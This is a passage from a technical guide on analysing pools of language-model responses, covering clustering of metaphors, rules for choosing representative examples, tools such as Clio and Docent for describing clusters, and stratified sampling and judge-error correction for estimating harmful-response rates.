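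That leaves the mixture model, for which BIC never selected a number of clusters near two. But the number selected fell from 42 to between 16 and 18 when the sample shrank, so it can't be the number of ideas. In another check on the new models, solutions with 32, 66 and 67 clusters came within 1,200 BIC points of one another. That is less than the penalty for two extra clusters, so the data give little basis for choosing between 32 clusters and about twice as many.

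### What the metaphors compare time to

Text labels give better evidence because the original claim was about ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, read each response and list everything the response compared time to, so a response with several metaphors got several labels. The model could add new labels as it read but couldn't merge any until it had read the whole pool.

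| Time compared to | All 750 new responses | 617 new responses with one metaphor | 2,150 original responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Effective number of classes | 6.23 | 1.86 | 7.11 |

The river is by far the most common metaphor in every column, and the weaver isn't second in any of them. People labelled only 15 responses, so the evidence is mostly one model's labels. As a check, a second instance of the same model saw only the text and named the main comparison in each response. The first instance had also listed that comparison for 100 of 100 new responses and 96 of 100 original ones. Both instances could make the same mistakes, but a river is easy to recognise.

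The effective number of classes is exp(H), where H is the entropy that semantic entropy uses. It gives the number of equally common classes that would have the same entropy. Two classes with half the pool each give 2. Three classes with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 2.45, because the smallest class adds little. The measure tends to be too low in small samples, which miss rare classes, so comparisons need pools of similar size.

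The effective number for the new responses depends heavily on how the evaluator treats lists. In response to a request for a metaphor, 132 responses listed several. These lists came from only 5 of the 15 models, and 26 of the 37 different comparisons appeared only in them. Counting every comparison gives an effective number of 6.23, while counting only the responses that give one metaphor yields 1.86. In the original pool, one model that answered with brainstormed lists supplied 36.8% of all the comparisons. Removing that model lowers the effective number from 7.11 to 2.05.

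Values near 2 come from one very common metaphor and several rare ones, so they don't confirm that there are two clusters. An evaluator who reports the effective number should also give the largest class's share. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the pattern as one dominant metaphor with a heavy tail, but the tail is only 15% of the single-metaphor responses in the new pool, so "heavy" seems too strong there.

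The labels therefore count against the two-cluster description but support the broader concern about concentration, which the new paper doesn't dispute. If anything, calling river and weaver the two main ideas made the responses sound more varied than they were. The weaver may have been more common among the 25 models in the original plot, whose responses nobody has labelled in this way.

Time was also an unusually favourable topic. In a separate labelling of 100 responses per topic, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the metaphors about time but 23% of those about nature. The effective number of ideas was 1.63 for time and 4.90 for nature.

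### How similar are different ideas?

Jiang and colleagues also measured convergence across 100 open-ended prompts. When one model answered a prompt 50 times, the average cosine similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Randomly paired responses, by comparison, had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2.

Schaeffer and colleagues object that random pairs of responses usually answer different prompts, so they share no topic, vocabulary or format. Any two sensible answers to the same question would be more alike than these pairs, whether models or people wrote them. A fairer baseline is the similarity between responses to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one that describes time as a river and one that describes it as a thief.

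They estimated this baseline from the 43 models' responses in two ways. For 50 prompts, they clustered the responses and compared pairs from different clusters, which gave a median similarity of 0.72. They also had Claude Fable 5 assign one core idea to each of 100 responses for 15 of the prompts, because the clusters came from the same embeddings as the similarity scores. Pairs with different ideas had a median of 0.70. Pairs from different prompts had a median of about 0.11, so most of the increase from 0.11 to 0.8 comes from answering the same question.

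Some convergence remains even against this baseline. Jiang and colleagues report that 61.2% of pairs of responses to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 under min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. Among pairs with different ideas, 20% exceeded 0.8 using the idea labels and 32% using the clusters. The same-prompt rate is therefore about two to three times as high.

That ratio is approximate. The 61.2% comes from answers by the same model, whereas the different-idea pairs come from all 43 models. The original charts also sort prompts by their average similarity, so the percentage may refer to prompts rather than pairs.

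The idea labels also show that cosine similarity is a weak guide to which responses to a single prompt share an idea. For the median prompt, a random pair of responses with the same idea had higher cosine similarity than a random pair with different ideas only 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Clustering the embeddings of responses to one prompt is therefore likely to mix some ideas together.

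A similar weakness appeared when the researchers changed the prompt. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery raised the participation ratio, which measures how many directions the embeddings spread in, from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance. Some new ideas may have gone uncounted, because the labelling model couldn't place 39% to 45% of the responses under the two reworded prompts that were labelled, up from 20%. The most common idea did fall from 48% to 34% of the responses the model could place.

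The two teams also interpret similarity between models differently. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar responses to each prompt and found that they came from about 8 of the 25 models on average. They regard this as convergence, since completely distinct models would give 1. But if the models were interchangeable, the 50 responses would come from about 22 of them, so 8 is closer to the result for distinct models. In the new metaphors, the average cosine distance was 0.341 across the whole pool and 0.191 within a single model. Differences between models account for the remaining 0.150, or 44% of the total.

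Schaeffer and colleagues quote the original paper as saying that the responses "form just two primary clusters", but another version of the paper is worded more cautiously. It describes two visually prominent regions in the plot, with the caveats that the random pairs only show the scale and aren't a matched baseline, and that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify. This claim about how the plot looks is much easier to defend than a claim about how many ideas the models have.

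Neither team knows how much people's answers to the same prompts would vary. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, so models that do it 80% or 90% of the time may be less varied than people or may be copying them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts from crowdworkers, but dropped the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

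## Choosing examples and descriptions to stand for each class

Once an evaluator has settled on the classes, they need to show readers what each class contains. They can present a few of its responses, describe it in words, or do both. Different rules for choosing the responses can give quite different impressions of the same class.

Suppose a class contains five refusals, and a judge has scored each one's firmness from 0 (invites the user to try again) to 10 (flat and final). The scores are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10.

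### Responses from the middle of a class

The centroid μ of these scores is their mean, (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 10)/5 = 3.2. No response scores 3.2, and no text corresponds to an average of several embeddings, so evaluators often take the nearest actual response:

r = argmin |x − μ|

Here argmin means the member x for which the quantity is smallest. This rule picks the response at 3. The medoid is instead the member with the smallest total distance to the other members y:

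r = argmin Σ d(x, y)

Suppose five responses lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a line. Their total distances to the other responses are 16, 13, 12, 13 and 34, so the medoid is the response at 2, which has the smallest total. The response at 10 raises the mean to 3.2, above the other four responses, but has less effect on the medoid.

The medoid rule and the centroid rule disagree only because they treat distance differently. For a response x in a class of n responses with centroid μ, the sum of squared distances to the responses y in the class, Σ|x − y|², equals n|x − μ|² plus a constant, so a medoid by squared distance is the response nearest to the centroid. Cosine distance between normalised embeddings is half the squared distance, so the rules agree there too. Evaluators who report a medoid should say which distance they used. With cosine distance, the centroid rule finds the same response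 with less computation, because it needs only one distance per response instead of one for every pair.

A central response isn't always a common one. If seven refusals score 0, 0, 0, 5, 10, 10 and 10, both rules pick the 5, which is the only moderate refusal in the class. This happens when a cluster combines two behaviours, and a reader who sees only the representative can't tell.

Engineers who model power grids face the same choice when they replace thousands of possible patterns of demand and weather with a few representative ones. *A review on recent advances in scenario aggregation methods* (Sangadiev, Gonzalez-Castellanos and Pozo, 2022) points out that a centroid weighted by the size of its group matches the overall values, while an actual member may not. In the first example, five times the mean is 16, the true total, but five times the medoid is only 10. Grid modellers can correct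 this by rescaling the chosen member's values, but evaluators can't rescale a property of a text, such as how firmly it refuses.

### Random members

A random rule picks each of the n members with probability 1/n, so the chance of picking a given kind of response matches how common it is in the class. In the example, a single draw could be anything from 0 to 10, but the average over many draws is 3.2. This makes random members the natural choice for estimating rates, since estimates based on central responses can be badly wrong. The choice within the class also doesn't depend on the embeddings, so it adds no further error from the similarity measure.

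The evaluator still has to decide how many members to draw from each class. Cenikj, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *SELECTOR*, drew the same number of test problems from every cluster to compare optimisation algorithms. Equal numbers suit an evaluator who wants to show a model's range, but one who wants to estimate a rate has to weight each class's results by its share of the responses.

### Covering the whole class

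Two other rules choose several representatives together. Farthest-first selection starts with any response, such as the medoid, and repeatedly adds the one farthest from everything chosen so far:

next = argmax min d(x, r)

The minimum is over the representatives r already chosen, and argmax picks the x for which this minimum is largest. Starting from the medoid, the rule chooses 2, then 10, then 0. It is a fast approximation to the k-centre problem, which is to choose k representatives that minimise the largest distance from any response to its nearest representative. Gonzalez proved in 1985 that with farthest-first selection, this distance is at most twice the smallest possible.

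Facility location minimises the total distance instead of the largest one:

minimise Σ min d(x, r)

The sum runs over all responses in the class. The name comes from the problem of choosing warehouse sites close to customers. With one representative, the answer is the medoid. With two, the answer is the response at 10 and the response at either 1 or 2, which gives a total distance of 4.

The two rules differ more clearly in a larger class. Suppose an evaluator wants two representatives for 100 refusals, of which 60 score 0, 39 score 3 and one scores 10. Facility location picks 0 and 3, because leaving out the 10 adds 7 to the total distance, while leaving out the 3s would add 117. The k-centre rule picks 10 and either 0 or 3, because it ignores how many responses each representative stands for. Facility location therefore shows the main variants of a class, while farthest-first selection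 finds the exceptions, including garbled text and scoring mistakes.

An evaluator who doesn't want to fix the number of representatives can set a similarity threshold instead. Cenikj and colleagues tried two selection rules that use one. In a dominating set, every response left out is similar to at least one that was chosen. A maximal independent set contains no two similar responses, and adding any other response would create a similar pair. If "similar" means at most 1 point apart, {0, 2, 10} satisfies both rules. The response at 10 appears in every selection because no other response is similar to it. If many responses in a pool are unlike any other, the selection could be too long to read.

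### Two meanings of "archetype"

In everyday English, an archetypal refusal is a model or typical example of a refusal, much like a prototype. In statistics, archetypes are extreme points that can be mixed to produce the rest of the data, while prototypes in machine learning are often cluster centres, as *Learning Extremal Representations with Deep Archetypal Analysis* (2020) explains. In the firmness example, the everyday archetype is probably the response at 2, and the statistical archetypes are the responses at 0 and 10.

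Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced archetypal analysis in 1994. For k archetypes, it solves

minimise Σᵢ |xᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼ zⱼ|², where zⱼ = Σᵢ βⱼᵢ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is a response and zⱼ is an archetype. The weights α and β can't be negative. The α for each response add up to 1, as do the β for each archetype. Each response is therefore approximately a mixture of archetypes, and each archetype is a mixture of responses. If the archetypes are at 0 and 10, the response at 3 is exactly 70% of the first and 30% of the second.

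The result depends on k, the number of archetypes. According to *Archetypal Athletes* (2011), a single archetype is the mean, while two or more lie on the boundary of the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains every point. If k equals the number of corners of the hull, the archetypes are those corners and the error is zero. The hull of points on a line has two corners, so two archetypes fit the five scores perfectly.

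Extremes are useful when behaviour varies by degree. If the archetypes are flat refusal and full compliance, the weights show how far each partial answer leans towards one or the other. But Cutler and Breiman warned that the method can be sensitive to outliers, according to *Consistency of archetypal analysis* (2020). If the 10 in the example is a scoring error and should be 4, the upper archetype moves from 10 to 4, while the medoid stays at 2. *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) adds that the optimisation problem is nonconvex, so software can settle on different archetypes from different starting points.

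Normalised embeddings cause a further difficulty because they all lie on the surface of a sphere, which makes every distinct response a corner of the hull, however ordinary. The method still searches for the few archetypes that best reproduce the rest, but being on the hull no longer marks a response as unusual. Reducing the number of dimensions first can help, but it carries the usual risks.

An archetype may also match no actual response. *Archetypal Athletes* avoids this by naming the players nearest to each archetype. Archetypoid analysis, which Epifanio (2016) describes in *Functional archetype and archetypoid analysis*, allows only real observations as extremes. Neither approach can supply an extreme that the pool lacks. *Probabilistic Archetypal Analysis* (2013) notes that the true archetype may lie outside the convex hull of the data. For example, if every refusal in a pool offers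 some help, no mixture of them is a flat refusal.

Epifanio argues, citing earlier research, that people interpret data more easily through extremes than through central points. Extremes may help readers learn what the scale is, but a reader who saw only the refusals at 0 and 10 would get a poor idea of how the model usually refuses.

### Prototypes and criticisms

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* that prototypes, or typical examples, rarely give people an adequate picture of complex data on their own. They pair prototypes with "criticisms", unusual examples that the prototypes represent poorly.

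Their method, MMD-critic, chooses prototypes that minimise the maximum mean discrepancy between the prototypes and the whole group:

MMD² = A − 2B + C

A is the average similarity between members of the class, B the average similarity between members and prototypes, and C the average similarity between prototypes. Only B and C depend on the choice. A high B means that the prototypes resemble the class, and a low C means that they don't repeat one another. The criticisms are then the members with the largest value of

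c(x) = |average similarity of x to the class − average similarity of x to the prototypes|

The full method also encourages criticisms to differ from one another.

In the firmness example, suppose similarity is 1 for equal scores and halves with each point of difference. With one prototype, the method picks the response at 2. Its average similarity to the class is 0.451, just above the 0.450 of the response at 1. For the other four responses, c is 0.13 at 0, 0.05 at 1, 0.12 at 3 and 0.20 at 10. The response at 10 has the largest c, so it is the criticism.

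Kim and colleagues also ran a pilot study with people. According to a peer review published by NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, people performed best when they had both prototypes and criticisms. The study was small and its data weren't model responses, so evaluators can't assume the same benefit for long texts. But they can easily repeat the comparison by giving readers different selections of examples and asking them to classify new responses.

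### Matching the rule to the purpose

| Rule | Choice in the example | What it favours | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the centroid | 3 | The middle, with a pull towards outliers | Showing a typical response |
| Medoid | 2 | The middle, with less effect from outliers | Showing a typical response |
| Random member | Any of the five | Each kind in proportion to its frequency | Estimating rates, writing descriptions |
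| Farthest-first | 2, then 10, then 0 | Unusual responses | Showing the full range, searching for unexpected behaviour |
| Facility location | 1 or 2, and 10 | Large groups within the class | Showing the main variants |
| Archetypal analysis | 0 and 10 | Extremes | Showing what a class ranges between |
| Prototype and criticism | 2 and 10 | A typical response and an exception | Explaining a class to readers |

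One example per class is rarely enough. A reader who sees only the medoid would conclude that these refusals are mild, and would not learn that one in five is completely firm. Showing the responses at 0, 2 and 10 takes little more space and gives both the usual case and the spread. The evaluator should label each example as typical or extreme and state how many responses resemble it, because readers may otherwise assume that the three kinds are equally common.

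Including a response close to another class, such as one with a silhouette near 0, also helps readers see where the evaluator put the boundary between the classes. They may reasonably decide that it should be elsewhere. In the locked-car example, a borderline response might be a refusal that names the tool a locksmith would use. Such a response isn't necessarily an extreme member of its class, because the flattest refusal may be far from the middle of the class but nowhere near a compliant answer.

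### Typical answers and shared causes

A response can have wording typical of its class even if the model produced it in an atypical way. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) grouped answers by both meaning and internal mechanism, then tested whether one answer's mechanism carried over to the rest of its group.

Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and 300 ambiguous questions, each answered 500 times. An embedding recorded each answer's meaning. To record its mechanism, the researchers used transcoders, which are trained approximations of parts of the model that break its computation into many separate features. For each feature active while the model read the question, they estimated how much it raised or lowered the scores that the model gave to the words of the answer. The clustering then minimised

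H + β[γD₁ + (1 − γ)D₂]

H is the entropy of the cluster shares, which penalises extra clusters. D₁ and D₂ are the average distances from the cluster centres in meaning and in mechanism. A higher β gives more clusters, and a higher γ gives more weight to meaning.

The resulting groups don't necessarily correspond to different factual answers. When the model answered a question about who sang a song, the coarsest grouping had three clusters, which differed mainly in style. Responses in the first named solo artists and put the song title in bold, those in the second named bands and gave some background, and those in the third named solo artists in plainer sentences. The artists' names varied widely within each cluster.

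To test the mechanisms, Cho and colleagues took one answer from each cluster and selected the 5 or 10 features with the largest effects on it. They strengthened or weakened these features while the model processed the question, a technique called steering. If the answers in a cluster share a cause, strengthening the features should raise the model's scores for the other answers in that cluster, and weakening them should lower those scores.

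They compared three sources of features: the medoid of each joint cluster, a random answer from the same joint cluster, and the medoid of each k-means cluster based on meaning alone. They use "medoid" for the answer closest to the cluster's centre in meaning and mechanism together, rather than the one with the smallest total distance to the others. As printed, their formula also multiplies the distance to the centre by the answer's probability, so it favours the less likely of two equally central answers. The table averages their results over nine settings of β and γ.

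| Source of the features | Correlation between steering strength and score change | Score change when strengthened fully | Score change when weakened fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medoid of a joint cluster | 0.29 | +0.48 | −1.68 |
| Random answer from a joint cluster | 0.16 | +0.15 | −1.15 |
| Medoid of a meaning-only cluster | −0.03 | −0.62 | −0.42 |

Steering with the medoid of a meaning-only cluster lowered the scores whether the researchers strengthened or weakened its features. Even a random answer from a joint cluster did better, so the fact that an answer is the most typical in its group is poor evidence that it shares a cause with the others.

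The first two rows differ only in the choice of representative, whereas the meaning-only medoids also come from different clusters. In those two rows, the medoid had a higher correlation than the random answer in all nine settings and a larger effect when strengthened. When weakened, the random answer had the larger effect in two settings.

In one case study, a randomly chosen answer represented its cluster poorly. The cluster contained answers saying that a production company had paid for something. Its medoid mentioned the production budget, and strengthening the medoid's features raised the score of every held-out answer tested, by 0.598 on average. The random answer called a programme a spinoff of another series, and strengthening its features raised the scores of only 70% of the held-out answers, by 0.068 on average.

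The correlations are modest even for the joint medoids, and the transcoders only approximate what the model computes. Still, the experiment gives a good reason not to explain a whole class by tracing why the model produced its most typical response. Two identical refusals could have different internal causes. An evaluator who makes a claim about causes should test it on other members of the class.

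### How Clio describes clusters

Examples take time to read, and evaluators often can't publish real conversations for privacy reasons. A language model can write a description of each class instead. An influential early system for this was Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic introduced in *Clio* in December 2024. It groups users' conversations with Claude rather than single responses, but evaluators can apply the same steps to a response pool:

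1. Extract facets, meaning chosen attributes of each conversation. Software counts simple ones, such as the number of turns. A language model writes others, such as a short summary of what the user wanted, and leaves out names and other private details.
2. Turn one written facet, usually the summary of the request, into an embedding of 768 dimensions.
3. Group the embeddings with k-means. A large dataset can have thousands of clusters.
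4. For each cluster, give a language model 50 random summaries from inside it and the 50 summaries closest to its centroid that belong to other clusters. The model writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words.
5. Build a hierarchy. Embed the names and descriptions, then group them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters. A language model proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, removes duplicates, assigns every cluster to a category and renames the categories to fit their contents. Repeat until only a few remain at the top.

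Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any whose description reveals private information. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost of processing 100,000 conversations at $48.81. They tried building the hierarchy with HDBSCAN and agglomerative clustering but preferred the language model's results. They say that conversations vary continuously and don't form well-separated groups, so the k-means clusters are convenient groupings of similar conversations rather than naturally distinct types.

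The facet determines what the clusters mean. If it describes the user's request, conversations about opening a locked car will share a cluster whether Claude helped or refused. Clio's users can colour the map by refusal rate to see how often Claude refused in each cluster. An evaluator who wants classes of behaviour should ask the summarising model what the assistant did, including whether it refused, gave warnings or left out steps.

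### Clio's tests

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages. They wrote 20 broad categories, and Claude generated more specific topics within each, then conversations about those topics. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without seeing the categories. Claude was then given the 20 categories and assigned each cluster to one. This put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations, covering 18 harmful or otherwise concerning categories, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute this partly to overlap between categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which may have affected both the test conversations and their classification.

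These figures show that the summaries and clusters preserved most of the information about topic, but not that Clio would have found the categories itself, since the researchers supplied them. When Clio built its own hierarchy from the ordinary conversations, most of the groups were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that combined explaining complex topics with fixing technology. The researchers' categories averaged roughly 1,000 conversations each, so the test provides little evidence about rare behaviour.

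People also checked real conversations and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The main failure was leaving out topics when a long conversation covered several. In 183 clusters, an average of 3% of the conversations didn't clearly belong, though many of these misplacements were subtle. Titles were accurate for 99% of clusters from random conversations and 96% of clusters from conversations flagged as potentially harmful, where the usual mistake was describing the harm too vaguely.

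### When the sample misrepresents the class

A language model can describe only the members it is shown. Suppose a cluster has 700 flat refusals packed closely together and 300 partial answers scattered around them. The 50 responses nearest to the centroid could all be flat refusals, and the model would name the cluster after them. A random sample of 50 would contain about 15 partial answers. Taking the first 50 in the file can be worse, because if the file lists responses by prompt, all 50 may answer the same question, and the description will be about that question.

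A cluster's name can leave out a small minority of responses even when it is based on a random sample. If 20 of 1,000 responses in a cluster comply with a harmful request, a sample of 50 has about a 35% chance of missing them all. Even if the sample contains one or two, the name should leave them out under Clio's instructions, because it has to reflect most of the statements. A cluster can therefore be correctly named "Declines to help open locked cars" when 20 of its responses explain how to open them.

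The remedy is to sample more members and ask separately about exceptions. With 150 members instead of 50, the chance of missing all 20 falls to about 4%. The model can then write one sentence on what most of the responses do and another on any that differ. The prompt could also include a few members chosen by farthest-first selection, as long as it identifies them as unusual.

### Contrasting a class with its neighbours

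A description can fit every member of a class and still be too broad. In the locked-car example, a model given only the long refusals might describe them as "discusses car locks, the law and locksmiths", which is accurate but also fits the long compliant answer. If the model is also given some nearby non-members, it is more likely to mention what sets the class apart, which here is that the responses withhold the method.

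Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, used this approach on data from LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for one. A language model wrote a short description of each prompt's topic and intent, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into 400 clusters with k-means. To name each cluster, they made a separate call to the model, giving it examples from the cluster, marked IN, and similar examples from elsewhere, marked OUT. They asked it to write a name and description that included the first set and excluded the second. Both Clio and this study take the contrasting examples from nearby because distant ones would be too easy to exclude. For example, the description "about cars" would be enough to separate locked-car responses from poems.

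An evaluator can test a description by giving it to a judge along with 50 members of the class and 50 nearby non-members, none of which the naming model has seen. If the judge accepts 48 of the members but also 40 of the non-members, the description is too broad. If the judge accepts 25 members and no non-members, the description covers only part of the class. Running the test on descriptions written with and without the OUT examples would show how much those examples help in that pool.

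Jung and colleagues found automatic naming less reliable at higher levels of the hierarchy. A hierarchy produced entirely by a language model mixed broad and narrow categories at the same level, so they revised it by hand. They added 10% of the higher-level categories and moved 13% of the 400 clusters (about 52). The final version had 8 top-level and 53 middle categories. Anyone who reports shares for such categories should also report how much of the hierarchy was changed by hand, since moving clusters changes the shares.

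A readable description isn't evidence that a class exists. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that describes clusters of conversations with a mathematical privacy guarantee. For each sampled conversation, a language model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list. The system adds random noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each cluster's description from the most common keywords. The system also adds noise to the cluster sizes, so an empty cluster can occasionally appear large enough to keep. When that happens, the system chooses keywords at random, and the model writes a description of the empty cluster from them.

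Keywords are also a poor fit for behavioural classes because words such as "car", "lock" and "wedge" could come from either instructions or a refusal to give them. If privacy rules require keywords, the list should include terms for what the model did, such as "refusal" and "partial answer".

### Docent's move away from search and clustering

Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, finds patterns in agent runs, which are records of language models carrying out tasks with software tools. In its earlier workflow, a user described what to look for, such as cheating or a faulty test environment. A language model searched the runs for it, and the software grouped the matches to show the most common kinds. Transluce no longer recommends search and clustering as a primary workflow, but keeps the documentation page for users with saved searches.

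The recommended replacement is a plugin for coding agents. The user asks a question, and the agent writes an analysis plan that combines database queries with steps in which language models read text. In "reduce-style" steps, a model combines many items into groups or a summary. In one example from Transluce, a judge first names the main failures in each run. The agent groups these into common categories, then divides each category further until a developer could act on it. The report cites the runs behind each claim, and users can open the plan to trace how the agent reached that claim.

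The notice gives no reason for the change and no measurements, so it isn't evidence that clustering embeddings gives worse groups. The new workflow still groups responses. The main difference is that a language model forms the groups for a stated question, and can divide one category finely while leaving another broad. This suits a developer who wants to fix failures, but it is less suitable for comparing the share of responses in each class between two models, because the boundaries could differ between analyses. For that comparison, the evaluator can turn the categories into a fixed rubric and have a judge apply it to every run, which Docent also supports.

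Transluce warns that each step can cite only the items passed directly to it, not those that earlier steps cited. If the last step receives only summaries, its citations point to the summaries, not the original runs. To let readers check a description against actual behaviour, an evaluator should also pass some of those runs to the final step.

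## What goes wrong when representatives are scored in place of the pool

Scoring only the representatives saves most of the work, but the resulting estimate can be wrong even if the classes are sensible and every score is correct.

### The error in the estimate

Let w_k be the share of class k, m_k the average score of all its responses and r_k the score of its representative. The true average for the pool is Σ w_k m_k, and the evaluator's weighted estimate is Σ w_k r_k. The difference between them is

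error = Σ w_k (r_k − m_k)

In the following example, a harmful response scores 1 and a harmless one scores 0. The representatives are medoids.

| Class | Share | Harmful rate | Medoid's score | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 70% | 2% | 0 | −1.4 points |
| Hedged answers | 25% | 10% | 0 | −2.5 points |
| Detailed answers | 5% | 60% | 1 | +2.0 points |

The true harmful rate is 0.70 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% + 0.05 × 60% = 6.9%. The weighted estimate is 5%, which is 1.9 points too low. The error is this small only because overestimating harm in the third class partly offsets underestimating it in the other two. If the third medoid had also been harmless, the estimate would have been 0%.

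With ten times as many responses, the evaluator could estimate the class shares more precisely, but the medoids would still come from the middle of each class and would probably get the same scores. Scoring the 30 most central responses in each class may not help much either, because harmful responses could be concentrated near the edges.

The estimate can also miss large changes in behaviour. Suppose a new version of the model gives harmful responses in 12% of the first class instead of 2%. The true rate doubles to 13.9%, but the medoid of that class is probably still a harmless refusal, so the estimate stays at 5%.

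Giving every representative the same weight adds a second error. With K classes, it equals

Σ (1/K − w_k) r_k

In the example, the unweighted average of 0, 0 and 1 is 33.3%. This is 28.3 points higher than the weighted estimate because the class of detailed answers has 5% of the responses but gets a third of the weight.

### Random draws within each class

The remedy is to draw responses at random from each class, average the scores within each class and weight the averages by class share. A random response from class k has an expected score of m_k, so the expected error is zero. Statisticians call this stratified sampling, with the classes as strata.

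One draw per class isn't enough. In the example, it would give an estimate of 5% about 53% of the time, 0% about 35% of the time, and 25% or more the rest of the time. These results average 6.9%, but any single one could be far off. With n_k draws from class k, the standard error, which measures how much the estimate typically varies from sample to sample, is

SE = √[Σ w_k² m_k(1 − m_k) / n_k]

This assumes that the pool is much larger than the sample. The table compares four ways of choosing 100 responses to score.

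| Method | Refusals | Hedged answers | Detailed answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample, ignoring the classes | About 70 | About 25 | About 5 | 2.5 points |
| Proportional to class share | 70 | 25 | 5 | 2.2 points |
| Equal numbers, weighted by class share | 33 | 33 | 34 | 2.2 points |
| Neyman allocation | 50 | 38 | 12 | 2.0 points |

Neyman allocation (Neyman, 1934) gives the smallest standard error for a fixed number of draws by making n_k proportional to w_k s_k, where s_k is the standard deviation of the scores in class k. For scores of 0 and 1, s_k = √[m_k(1 − m_k)], which is 0.14, 0.30 and 0.49 for the three classes. Detailed answers get more than their proportional share of draws because their scores vary most, and refusals get less because nearly all of them score 0. A simple random sample would need about 165 responses to match the precision of Neyman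 allocation with 100.

s_k depends on the harmful rates, which the evaluator is trying to measure. A common solution is to score a few responses from each class first. But ten random refusals would include no harmful ones about 82% of the time, and the formula would then allocate no further draws to the refusal class, which holds 70% of the pool. Every class should therefore get a minimum number of draws, whatever the first scores are.

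Equal numbers do almost as well as Neyman allocation in this example. They also don't require any estimate of s_k.

Stratified sampling doesn't require the clusters to match behavioural classes. Compared with a simple random sample, proportional allocation reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by Σ w_k (m_k − m)² / n, where m is the rate for the whole pool. If the clusters reflect only topic and every topic has the same harmful rate, the reduction is zero, so the clustering doesn't improve the estimate but doesn't make it worse either. An estimate from medoids, however, can be badly wrong if the clustering is bad.

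With a very small budget, medoids may still give a closer estimate than random sampling. An estimate from three random responses, one from each class, has a standard error of 12.6 points, while the estimate from the medoids is off by 1.9. A simple random sample needs about 180 responses to bring its standard error down to 1.9 points. However, the evaluator cannot tell from the medoids whether they are off by 1.9 points or by 8.9, as they would be for the new version of the model, whereas a random sample can be used to estimate how far off its own result might be.

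### Labelling the whole pool with a judge

A judge could instead label every response. This removes the error from choosing representatives but adds the judge's mistakes, which don't average out in a larger pool either.

The evaluator can correct for these mistakes by measuring two rates on responses that people have labelled. Sensitivity is the fraction of harmful responses that the judge flags, and specificity is the fraction of harmless responses that it doesn't flag. If p is the true harmful rate, the judge flags a fraction

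q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. If the judge flags 10% of the pool, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%. In a pool of 1,000 responses, about 67 are harmful and the judge catches 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 933 harmless ones, so nearly half of its 100 flags are wrong.

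When harm is rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. If the true specificity is 0.93, the corrected rate is 4.1%, and if it is 0.97, the rate is 9.1%. Lowering the sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70 only raises the rate from 6.7% to 7.7%. If people label 200 harmless and 100 harmful responses to measure specificity and sensitivity, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 2.0 points. Neyman allocation achieved the same precision with 100 labels in the earlier example. The 300 labels are more useful if the evaluator can use the same judge on many pools.

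That reuse is risky because a judge may make more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's. Suppose a second model also has a true rate of 6.7%, but writes long safety explanations that the judge often misreads, which lowers specificity to 0.90. The judge flags 14.7% of its responses. Correcting with the first model's figures gives 12.9%, almost twice the true rate. The evaluator should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each model and, where possible, for each large class.

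A judge's labels can also serve as the strata. In the example, 53% of the flagged responses are harmful, compared with 1.5% of the rest. If people score 100 responses, with 31 drawn at random from the flagged group and 69 from the rest, the standard error is 1.6 points, lower than with any of the methods based on the three classes. The estimate also stays valid if the judge's error rates are unknown or have changed, because people supply all the scores and the judge only sorts responses into groups.

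### Representative questions for benchmarks

Several studies have measured how well representatives work for benchmarks, where researchers group test questions instead of responses. Running a model on every question is expensive, so they run it on one question from each group and weight the results by group size. The score is calculated the same way as for responses, with pass rates in place of harmful rates. Researchers usually group questions by how earlier models did on them. Those results are more closely related to the score than text embeddings are, so the representatives should be more reliable than those from an ordinary response pool.

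Anchor Points, by Rajan Vivek and colleagues, is one of two methods from 2024 that became standard points of comparison. It identifies questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. *HoloCosm* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the distance between two questions is one minus the correlation of earlier models' scores on them. The method picks the medoid, or most central question, of each group and weights it by the size of the group.

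TinyBenchmarks, by Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues, uses item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing. These estimate the chance that a model with ability θ passes a question:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

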